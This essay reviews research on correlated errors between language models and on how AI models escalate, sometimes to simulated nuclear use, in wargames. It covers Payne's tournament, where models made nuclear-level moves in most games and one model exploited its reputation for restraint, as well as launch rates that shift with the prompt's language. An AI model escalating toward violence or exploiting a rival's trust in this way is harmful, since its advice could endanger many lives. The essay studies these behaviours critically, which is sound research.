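Two good models will agree on most test questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. Pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, pairs among 349 models did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent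 by chance.

Shared lineage explains part of this. On the second leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement and a shared base design about 8, other things being equal. Two related Llama models on the first leaderboard gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. Accuracy also increased agreement. On the first leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often, while a shared developer added only 2. Rival governments that each buy the most accurate model available may therefore make similar mistakes even if the models are unrelated.

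Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. When a Google model and one from a smaller firm, Writer, both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

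similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Take two models that each get 90 per cent of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right 81 per cent of the time and both would pick the same wrong answer another 0.33 per cent, so the expected agreement is 81.33 per cent. If they actually agree on 90 per cent of questions, their similarity is (0.9 − 0.8133)/(1 − 0.8133), or about 0.46. Zero would mean that they agree no more than independent models, and 1 that they always agree. (The full measure also takes account of how confident each model is in each option.)

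Among 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even though the researchers compared each model only with models from other developers. Harder questions explained little of the rise. The rise was stronger in models that had been further trained to follow instructions, so this training may make models more alike.

Some shared mistakes, however, come from the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, often because that option was especially tempting. People might well fall for it too. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model had the right answer. A ministry that polls several models to guard against one model's mistakes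 could easily end up with a mistake that most of them share.

### Open-ended answers

Studies of open-ended writing are somewhat closer to crisis advice, because Ardia's officer doesn't choose from a list with one right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of 100 requests from each of 25 models. They converted each answer into a string of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close the strings were, with 1 as a perfect match. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and when asked to describe a range of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause because developers keep their training secret, but they suggested shared data pipelines or training on AI-generated text.

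A similarity score above 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that two answers express the same idea. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of those pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers mentioned a river. Neither team collected answers from people for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that different prompts reliably made the answers more varied, and a ministry's instructions could do the same to advice, even unintentionally.

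### From test questions to crisis advice

All of these studies gave every model the same question. In a crisis, Ardia would ask what Belland was preparing, Belland would ask the same about Ardia, and each would give its advisor reports that the other lacked. If both advisors tended to overestimate threats, each would overstate the danger from the other country. This could lead both states to keep escalating in response to each other, even though their advisors' answers looked nothing alike.

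The studies also don't measure whether two advisors would favour the same risky move at the same time. After correction for chance, the 60 per cent agreement on wrong answers becomes 0.4. Using that as the shared fraction in the earlier game of Chicken would raise the collision rate from 11 to 20 per cent, but choosing the same wrong answer about chemistry is very weak evidence of when an advisor will recommend sending destroyers. The two error studies cover models from early 2025 or before. If similarity has kept rising with accuracy, current models make even more similar mistakes, but that wouldn't show that they give the same advice in a crisis.

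### Chinese and Western models in one crisis

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* describes a simulated Greenland crisis in which eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada over five rounds. The three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6) chose escalatory actions such as sanctions or military signalling about 32 per cent of the time on average, compared with 24 per cent for the five Western models.

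The differences within each group were larger than this gap. The Chinese models ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 38 per cent for Kimi, and the Western ones from 19 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 32 per cent for Grok 4.2. DeepSeek escalated less than both Grok and the French model Mistral Large 3. If Ardia knew only that Belland's advisor was Chinese, it could infer little about what the advisor was likely to recommend.

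The prompt made a bigger difference than the models' country of origin. In the English-language games, the rate of escalatory actions rose from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent when the prompt presented an American takeover as a real possibility. All eight models escalated more, Claude only slightly and Kimi the most. When the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, the rate was 10.9 per cent.

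These figures warrant caution because the archive mixes real games with games from a mock program that stood in for the models. The paper's classification identifies no Danish or Chinese-language games as real, but the averages by country of origin include them. The English sample also appears to include 317 mock games out of 2,572, since its number of recorded actions fits all the English games, not only the real ones.

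The older CSIS foreign-policy benchmark, in which models gave different advice to different countries, also showed similarities between Chinese and American models. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Llama model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did.

### One model in two languages

Rival governments often work in different languages, and two copies of the same model can give different advice depending on the language. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise an invented country, Alpha, on the last move of a board game about control of a resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game with no risk of retaliation. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or morality. Each model played each scenario 30 times per language. The table gives launch rates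 for six of the models, first when the two sides are level and then when Alpha is already winning and doesn't need to launch.

| Model | Level, English | Level, Japanese | Winning, English | Winning, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 17% | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 88% | 97% | 79% | 85% |
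| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 87% | 100% | 97% |

Who developed a model is a poor predictor of its behavior in these results. Opus and Sonnet come from the same company, but given the same English prompt, Opus never launched when the sides were level and Sonnet almost always did. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max come from rival companies in rival countries, yet both launched every time when the prompt was in English.

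Suppose Belland's advisor is a copy of Sonnet working in Japanese, and Ardia tests its own copy in English with the two sides evenly matched. Ardia's copy recommends a launch 93 per cent of the time, so Ardia will expect a launch, but Belland's copy recommends one only 17 per cent of the time. Two copies working in English would agree in about 87 per cent of paired runs (0.93² + 0.07²), but one in each language would agree in only 22 per cent.

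Touchent then told Sonnet which language to reason in, using the scenario where Alpha is winning. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched 93 per cent of the time when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. Translating only the prompt lowered the rate from 93 to 80 per cent, a drop that could be chance. Without the instruction to reason in English, Sonnet had launched in only 40 per cent of English runs, so adding that one sentence more than doubled the rate.

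Japanese may be a special case because of Japan's history with nuclear weapons, and French and Portuguese had less consistent effects. The study didn't test Chinese or Russian. It also presented the decision as a board game, because some models refuse to answer a direct question about nuclear use. A ministry's advisor would receive far more information than a single page of rules.

### The same copy asked twice

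Ardia could match the model, the language and the prompt and still predict Belland's advice badly. In English, Sonnet launched in 12 of 30 identical runs, or 40 per cent. Two such runs would agree only 52 per cent of the time (0.4² + 0.6²), barely more often than two coin tosses. Ardia could run its copy a thousand times and learn the odds accurately, but it still wouldn't know which answer Belland's officer got. Its prediction would improve if Belland also ran its advisor many times and followed the most common answer.

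Written advice varies too. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked several models, all now old, to recommend responses in their own words. The recommendations differed substantially in meaning between runs. Even with the randomness setting at zero, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could change the recommendation. Their measure compares whole texts, so it may also pick up differences that wouldn't change which ships a state sends. This inconsistency undermines Ardia's prediction, but it also makes the two states less likely to receive matching advice.

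### Different theories of deterrence

Identical advice can lead to different decisions if the people who receive it hold different doctrines. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) compares Western and Russian ideas of deterrence. In the Western idea, a state threatens a response to discourage an attack. The Russian term, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining" and includes acting early to hold a rival back, in peacetime as well as in war.

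If Belland followed the Russian idea and Ardia the Western one, Belland might send frigates early to restrain Ardia. Ardia's staff would expect a state that wants to deter them to issue a warning and wait, so they could mistake the frigates for the start of an attack. Zatsepina argues that AI will probably amplify such misreadings, because each state designs its systems around its own assumptions and opaque software makes those assumptions harder to notice. Zatsepina's argument is conceptual and is not evidence of how Russia actually uses AI in nuclear decisions.

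An AI advisor's recommendations could also conflict with its own government's military doctrine. If Belland's advisor had learned about deterrence mainly from English-language books, it might recommend issuing a warning, even though Belland's officers were trained to move first. Ardia's copy of the model would then predict the advice correctly but mispredict Belland's decision if the officers followed their training.

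### What a rival could observe

Ardia has the best chance of identifying the base model of Belland's advisor. Governments announce some of their suppliers, and the Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT described their use of Llama in a published paper. A ministry that quietly downloads open weights leaves much less evidence. Analysts could test for an undisclosed base model by looking for shared mistakes, as with the Google and Writer models, but they would need Belland's advisor to answer many of their questions.

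A rival state could see only part of a model's later training. Ardia could question the commercial version and learn how its developer had trained it to behave, but it couldn't see what Belland's ministry had added. What Ardia learned would also go out of date quickly if Belland replaced its models within 30 days of each new release, as Hegseth wants the American forces to do.

The instructions and secret data would stay hidden unless someone stole or leaked them. Ardia can guess that Belland's officers type in their own language, but it can't tell which language the system is instructed to reason in. The reasoning language made the larger difference in Touchent's test.

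Doctrine is partly public because states publish policy documents and hold exercises that others can watch. But Zatsepina notes that Russia's 2024 nuclear policy stresses keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

Ardia can therefore underestimate or overestimate how similar the two advisors are. It may not suspect that advisors from different companies share a blind spot, or it may recognise its own model in Belland's ministry and trust its prediction of what that advisor will say, unaware that one line of instructions has made the prediction worthless.

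## How AI models behave when they face each other in simulated crises

Researchers who simulate a crisis write the instructions for both sides, whereas Ardia could never learn what instructions Belland's advisor was given. Researchers can also run the same crisis many times. In the best-known simulations, the models play the leaders and choose every move, rather than advising anyone. They usually escalate, sometimes to nuclear strikes, but researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the models and how much from the games.

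### One model in charge of eight countries

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early simulation. Eight invented countries, named after colours and loosely based on real ones, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day, a language model acting for each country wrote its private reasoning and chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. It could also send messages. Another model then summarised the consequences. Simulations began with a neutral scenario, an invasion or a cyberattack.

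Each simulation was a same-model game, in which one model ran all eight countries. The five models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human ratings to be more helpful and less harmful. All five showed some form of escalation, and most escalated even from the neutral start. The escalation was often sudden. Countries tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases one of them used nuclear weapons.

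Rivera and colleagues ran an early test of what happens when rivals share a model, but they never put different models on different sides, so their results can't show whether sharing a model made the escalation worse. All five models they tested are also long out of date.

### A nuclear tournament

The King's College London simulations that Leo Keay considered too abstract used newer models and a more detailed game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

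On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time, without seeing the other's choice. Their 30 options, adapted from Kahn's ladder, ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Each option had a number from −95 to 1,000 that the models couldn't see. The side whose option had the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

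By Payne's count, models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 95 per cent of the games (all but one). They threatened strategic nuclear strikes, which target cities, in 76 per cent. Full-scale nuclear war was rare, occurring three times. The menu had eight options for giving ground, from a symbolic concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of moves. When one side made a nuclear move, even an announcement, the other de-escalated on the next turn only 25 per cent of the time.

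The 95 per cent figure probably overstates actual nuclear use. It covers every move at or above "Limited Nuclear Use" on the ladder, and two of the higher rungs are threats rather than strikes. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat and nobody had used a nuclear weapon. If these came from three separate games and no strike followed in any of them, the true figure would be 17 games out of 21, or 81 per cent.

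The figure is also for whole games, each with about 31 moves across both sides. In an appendix, Payne counts 28 moves at or above limited nuclear use that were followed by another turn. Final-turn moves could add at most 42 more, so moves at this level made up between 4 and 11 per cent of all 658. Even a small risk on each move can make a nuclear strike likely over a whole game. If every move had an independent 5 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 80 per cent of games of this length would include at least one.

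Newer models have since replaced all three that Payne tested, as he expected.

### What the rules rewarded

Payne finds the unused concessions puzzling and suggests two explanations. Training may have taught the models how to escalate but not how to give in, or they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler possible explanation is the scoring, in which territory decides who wins. If Ardia makes a minor pullback, worth −25, while Belland holds large military exercises, worth 40, Belland gains territory. A concession might limit Ardia's military losses, but it could gain Ardia territory only if Belland conceded even more.

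Another rule rewarded the first nuclear strike. The game scored a threat against cities at 350 until a player had used a nuclear weapon, and at the full 850 or 950 afterwards. This gave players a reason to use a smaller nuclear weapon first, so that their later threats would have more effect. The game didn't show the models these scores, but it did show them the results of earlier turns, from which they may have learned what worked.

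The written scenarios also punished retreat. In one, allies would abandon any leader who looked weak, and in another, the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate". Real governments sometimes lose more by backing down than by standing firm, so these are reasonable crises to study. But because every scenario and the scoring punished retreat, the fact that the models never retreated is weak evidence about the models themselves.

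### Deadlines

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Results against other models | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Games in which it reached limited nuclear use or higher | 17% | 100% |
| Median of its highest move in each game | 175 (tactical nuclear weapons moved forward) | 900 (between a threat against cities and a final warning) |

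On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, the model's reasoning was that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but the alternative was certain defeat. That was a fair reading of the game, because play stopped at the deadline and the side with more territory won, so the other side had no later turn to retaliate. Touchent's board game also ended with the model's move. But if Ardia fired on Belland's frigates an hour before a negotiating deadline, it would still have to deal with Belland the next morning.

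Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The games without a deadline were about alliances and rising powers, while the games with one were about scarce minerals, a military standoff, the survival of a regime and the fear of a first strike. In the first-strike scenario, the players read that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Payne mentions earlier first-strike rounds without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back despite this wording. That would suggest the deadline mattered, but his list of the 21 games includes no such round. A cleaner test would run the same scenario twice, changing only the deadline.

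### Accidents

GPT-5.2 reached full-scale nuclear war in two games without choosing it. It had chosen a final warning in one and several tactical strikes in the other, but a random accident turned each move into an attack on cities. Only Gemini deliberately chose full-scale war, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game. Claude threatened cities in most of its games but never attacked them.

In Payne's game, each nuclear-level move had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of an accident that raised it by one to three rungs on the escalation ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew the increase was unintended. If two sides each make ten such moves with a 10 per cent chance of an accident each time, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. In the tournament, 86 per cent of games had at least one accident.

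An accident does more harm when the players are already high on the escalation ladder. Three extra rungs turn an announcement that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" into a nuclear threat, but they turn a series of tactical strikes into the destruction of a capital. GPT-5.2's accidents were bad luck, but it had already chosen to escalate far enough that an accident could take it to the top of the ladder.

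### The objective

Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected AI players to escalate, but at first theirs didn't. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes their simulated border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, whose AI players set their own goals. The two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

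Changing one side's instructions produced the result that changing its weapons had not. Instructions had a similarly strong effect in the simulated Greenland crisis. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Even if a version led to nuclear use in half of all games, there would be a one in eight chance of seeing none in three runs.

League and Dawson's players also described moves in their own words, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson say they can't tell which difference between the games mattered. They propose a test that uses one scenario and one fixed version of one model, and varies whether players have set goals and whether they choose moves from a menu or describe them freely. This would take a few hundred runs.

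If the objective turns out to be the main cause of escalation, a model's calm behaviour without one will be weak evidence of how it would behave in a ministry, because governments will give their advisors objectives. Ardia would tell its system to keep the garrison supplied, and Belland would tell its own to stop Ardia from fortifying the reef. But a ministry can rewrite an objective in an afternoon, for instance by adding that a naval battle counts as failure.

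### Training text and later training

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) traces the escalation to the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve. Far fewer authors have written about how to end a nuclear war after a few strikes, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is a larger war. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on rivals believing them. Officials express their doubts in closed meetings, and those discussions probably never reach the training data.

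Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but don't claim to have tested it. League and Dawson's players had presumably been trained on much the same texts, yet they avoided war until Red received its objective. Both explanations could be right if models draw on writing about threats mainly when told to win.

Training on human ratings seems to matter as well. GPT-4-Base, the only model in the 2024 study without it, escalated more than the others. Payne suspects that such training made GPT-5.2 cautious in games without a deadline, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this caution. He can't check this because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training.

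A user can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the 2024 study's neutral scenario with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. They ran ten simulations for each setting and scored each action on a scale from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for a nuclear attack.

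| Change to the game | Average escalation score per country | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (randomness set to 1) | 6.37 | |
| Randomness lowered to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Randomness lowered to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Model must first write how to balance its objectives against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model must first write about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

With the de-escalation prompt, nuclear attacks disappeared. Adding a summary of escalation research, in 50 words or fewer, to the prompt lowered the score by only 8 per cent. Telling the model what to think about therefore helped much more than giving it some of the knowledge that Panda and Reddie consider scarce, although such a short summary can convey very little of that knowledge.

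Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model in one scenario is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. They also applied each change to all eight countries at once, whereas Ardia can rewrite only its own prompt. They didn't measure whether the countries still achieved their aims, or consider that lowering the randomness increases the risk of mirrored advice.

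### Why playing a leader differs from advising one

Rivera and colleagues distinguish between models that advise people and models that act alone. They thought models were more likely to be used as advisers, and feared that overloaded officials would approve the advice with little thought. But neither their simulation nor Payne's included officials. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a shorter account of his tournament, Payne says the results matter partly because models are starting to support human strategists. However, supporting a strategist is a very different role from acting alone, as the models did in both simulations.

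A model that acts as a player is given a role. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of high risks, so a model that played him recklessly may have been following its instructions. A defence ministry would not give its advisor such a character. A player's choice also takes effect at once, whereas Ardia's president could reject part of the advice. An advisor milder than these players could still do harm, for example by making a hesitant leader feel certain.

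The games also can't show what human leaders would have done in the same position. Panda and Reddie stress that games between models produce data about models, not about people. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in their Taiwan Strait wargame, though the models they used are now old. Payne describes those models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, summarizes the comparison more cautiously, saying that the models' responses can be more aggressive and that they shift when the scenario changes.

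The benchmark comes closer to advice, because Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a named country in 76 kinds of nuclear crisis. The five options were no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force. Each model answered every prompt five times. Each recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. This is roughly what one would expect from models that had learned from public strategy writing, in which nuclear threats are common and nuclear use is rare.

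Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached limited nuclear use or higher in every game it played with a deadline, but as an advisor it recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The number of turns explains only part of this difference. Payne's deadline games lasted about 11 turns on average, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of choosing a strike on each turn would do so at least once in only about 20 per cent of such games. The rest of the difference could come from the role, the deadline, the scoring or the rival's earlier moves.

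The benchmark makes two other explanations less likely: alarming wording and a fixed list of options. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some prompts saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the rate of nuclear threats and strikes by 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by no more than 8.3 for any model, so alarming wording alone probably doesn't account for GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline. The researchers also repeated a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added to the options. Models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Reviewers could match most of these proposals to an option already on the list. A fixed list leaves out some intermediate choices, but it doesn't seem to force models into nuclear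 ones.

Advice also varied with the country being advised and from one run to the next. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others, so an official who asked only once could not know whether the model might have given the opposite advice on another run.

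The benchmark tests the advice that models give, but it doesn't simulate a rival who responds or a leader who can refuse the advice. Payne's tournament does include interaction between rivals, but the models in it don't act as advisors.

### How to test advice directly

The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) proposes experimental wargames to study how AI decision support might change a nuclear crisis. To test two governments that both use AI advisors, such a game would need human teams on both sides, one playing Ardia and the other Belland. Each team would have its own objective and secrets and could propose any move. The organisers would randomly assign games to four groups: no advisors, an advisor for Ardia only, an advisor for Belland only, and advisors for both.

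Suppose shots are fired in 20 per cent of games without advisors and in 25 per cent of games where only one side has an advisor. If each advisor adds 5 points, the figure with two advisors should be 30 per cent. If it is 45 per cent, the other 15 points come from the two advised sides reacting to each other, as the feedback view predicts. If the figure is instead 20 per cent in all four groups, the people who think leaders decide the outcome have a much stronger case.

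The organisers could also use copies of one model in half of the games with two advisors and unrelated models in the other half, a comparison missing from the 2024 study. They should record both what the advisor recommended and what the team then did, because an advisor that gives dangerous advice will look safe if the team ignores it.

Running enough games would be difficult. The organisers would need about 270 games in each group, or nearly 1,100 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting those extra 15 points at the usual statistical threshold. The Hoover Institution's wargame had 48 teams, enough for 24 games of this kind.

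A smaller version could measure response ratios directly. Each participant would see a single rival move and choose a response, with or without an advisor, and outside judges would rate the size of both the move and the response. Multiplying Ardia's average ratio by Belland's would roughly indicate whether an exchange between them would settle. This design leaves out everything people learn about a rival during a crisis, but it needs hundreds of individuals instead of a thousand games.

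Researchers could also have models play the leaders and give each one a separate AI advisor. They could run thousands of these games, but the results would be useful only if the simulated leaders accepted and rejected advice about as often as real leaders do. Lamparth and colleagues' simulated officials made much the same choices whatever character the prompt gave them, so researchers would first have to compare simulated leaders with people who had received the same advice.

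## Whether predictability calms a crisis or invites pressure

Suppose Ardia's ministry runs its copy of Belland's advisor several hundred times and learns that the advisor almost never recommends firing first. Ardia could keep its strike aircraft on the ground, because it no longer fears a surprise attack. It could also send its destroyers right up to Belland's frigates, because it expects the frigates not to fire.

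The argument that predictability calms a crisis rests on CSIS's point that restraint is harder to encourage the less each side knows about the balance of capabilities and resolve. The closest available test with AI is Payne's nuclear tournament, in which each of three models played one crisis against a copy of itself. The models played leaders, not advisors, and the three games went very differently.

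### Three models against their copies

| Model on both sides | Scenario | First nuclear-level move | Length of game | How credible each side found the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A rising power challenges a dominant one | Turn 4 | 7 turns | High |
| GPT-5.2 | A test of alliance leadership | Turn 6 | 40 turns | High |
| Gemini 3 Flash | A contest over minerals, with a deadline | Turn 1 | 9 turns | Low |

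A nuclear-level move in these games can be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, and neither copy of GPT-5.2 went further than that. After 40 turns of the GPT-5.2 game, one side led by 0.48 points, about a tenth of the lead it needed to win outright, whereas the Claude game ended in an outright win.

On every turn, the models rated whether the rival's actions matched its announcements and whether it followed through on its aims. Payne concludes from the game between two copies of Claude that mutual credibility can speed up escalation. In his account, each copy believed the other's threats and escalated confidently instead of backing down. He calls this pattern a "credibility trap".

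Payne's three games don't support this as a general rule. GPT-5.2's copies also found each other credible, and their game was the calmest. Gemini's copies distrusted each other and reached the nuclear level first. He describes the two Claudes as the pairing with the highest mutual credibility, but over the whole tournament rivals rated GPT-5.2 highly credible slightly more often than they did Claude.

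Payne cites the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow for the idea that credibility can embolden as easily as it restrains, depending on what each side is credibly committed to doing. Two states that expect restraint from each other can wait, while two that expect escalation have a reason to move first. The GPT-5.2 and Claude games fit this idea, but so would almost any pair of results unless someone measured the commitments before play began.

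The scoring also offers a simpler explanation of the Claude game. By turn 5, one copy was 3.95 points behind, and a deficit of 5 would have lost it the game. It expected more conventional attacks and reasoned that it couldn't win by conventional means alone. On turn 7 it threatened the rival's cities, a move rated 850 on the game's hidden scale, while the other copy made a lesser nuclear threat rated 350. The higher-rated move gained territory, and the copy that had been losing won. Its belief in the rival's resolve may have convinced it that the attacks would continue, but the scoring gave it a reason to escalate anyway. The two copies were the same model, but in different positions they chose moves 500 points apart on the deciding turn.

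With only one game per model, each in a different scenario, nobody can separate the effects of the model, the scenario and luck. The challenger in the Claude game had been told that its opportunity might not come again, and only the Gemini game had a deadline. The record of the Gemini game is also inconsistent. Payne lists it as lasting nine turns but quotes Gemini from turn 16, in a scenario that was supposed to end after 15. His full results are online and should show which figure is wrong.

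Another comparison in the paper does keep the scenario fixed. When GPT-5.2 played its copy in the alliance crisis, neither went beyond the announcement, worth 125. When GPT-5.2 played Claude, the highest move was a nuclear attack on a military base in the rival's homeland, worth 575. The game between Claude and Gemini reached 850. These are again single games, but they suggest that the calm between the two copies of GPT-5.2 depended on both being restrained.

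### How well the models predicted their rivals

The table compares the models' forecasts of their rivals' next moves with what the rivals did.

| Forecaster | Average error, in points | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Overall tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 85 | 66% | 6% | 6 points too high |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% | 43 points too low |
| Gemini | 149 | 51% | 8% | 55 points too high |

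Payne calls the models generally accurate, but errors measured in points are hard to interpret because the rungs of the ladder are unevenly spaced. Limited sanctions are worth 20 and all-out conventional war 100, so an error of 80 points can cover almost everything a state might do short of nuclear threats. Higher up, 80 points is less than the gap between most neighbouring rungs. If a model predicted large military exercises (40) and the rival then launched a full-scale assault (80), the prediction would still be within 50 points. Payne also doesn't say how well a simple rule, such as predicting that the rival will repeat its last move, would have done.

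Accidents probably account for some of the error. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post criticizing the tournament, objects that the game's random accidents could only make a move more aggressive. Accidents affected 46 of the 658 moves. If each raised a move by 175 points and nobody predicted it, they would add about 12 points to the average error.

The averages don't show whether a model predicted its own copy better than it predicted other models, because Payne doesn't report the two separately. Claude made only about 14 of its roughly 190 forecasts against its copy. Even if all 14 had been perfect, its average error against the other models would have been 92, close to its published overall average of 85, so that average tells us almost nothing about the 14 forecasts. GPT-5.2 made about 80 of its 280 forecasts against its copy. If those had missed by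 an average of 30 points, its average error against other models would have been about 124.

The online results include every forecast and every move, so someone could calculate the real figures. Even then, a low forecast error for GPT-5.2 against its copy might only mean that a rival that never goes above 125 is easy to predict. A fair comparison would need copies and other models playing the same scenario many times.

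One hint comes from the models' written reasoning, where GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to "poor self-calibration". Payne thinks Claude did this deliberately, and that GPT-5.2, which valued consistency, wrongly assumed Claude reasoned the same way. That assumption would have been roughly right about a copy of GPT-5.2. Ardia makes the same assumption on purpose when it asks its own advisor what Belland's will say, and it would be badly misled if Belland had switched to another model without announcing it.

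### When a restrained rival changed course

The worst forecasts came in games with deadlines, when models that had grown used to GPT-5.2's restraint expected more of it.

| Scenario and turn | Forecast | What GPT-5.2 chose | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals, turn 15 of 15 | Claude: full-scale conventional assault | One tactical nuclear strike | 370 |
| Standoff, turn 11 of 12 | Claude: nuclear demonstration | Threat to destroy cities | 600 |
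| Regime survival, turn 19 of 20 | Gemini: all-out conventional war | Several tactical nuclear strikes | 625 |
| First strike, turn 5 of 15 | Gemini: threat against military forces | Final warning before a strategic strike | 600 |

In the standoff, Claude was ahead by 3.98 points and close to winning. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that its rival's resolve might be weakening. In the first-strike game, Gemini came closer to recognizing the danger. It wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only another threat.

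A forecaster can have a low average error and still miss the one move that matters. Suppose a model is wrong by 20 points on each of 18 quiet turns and by 625 on the next. Its average error is (18 × 20 + 625)/19, or about 52 points, which is lower than any model's in the tournament. If Ardia's analysts judged their copy of Belland's advisor by its average accuracy in peacetime, they could likewise overrate its ability to predict the move that matters.

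Payne writes that GPT-5.2 turned its reputation for restraint into a weapon, though he leaves open whether it meant to. The reasoning he quotes from the regime-survival game suggests that it escalated because of the deadline. GPT-5.2 was losing with only one more turn to come, and its stated aim was to match an expanded nuclear attack that it expected from Gemini. The quoted reasoning doesn't mention taking Gemini by surprise. A player can therefore surprise its opponent without either planning to deceive, if it faces a pressure that its past behaviour doesn't reflect.

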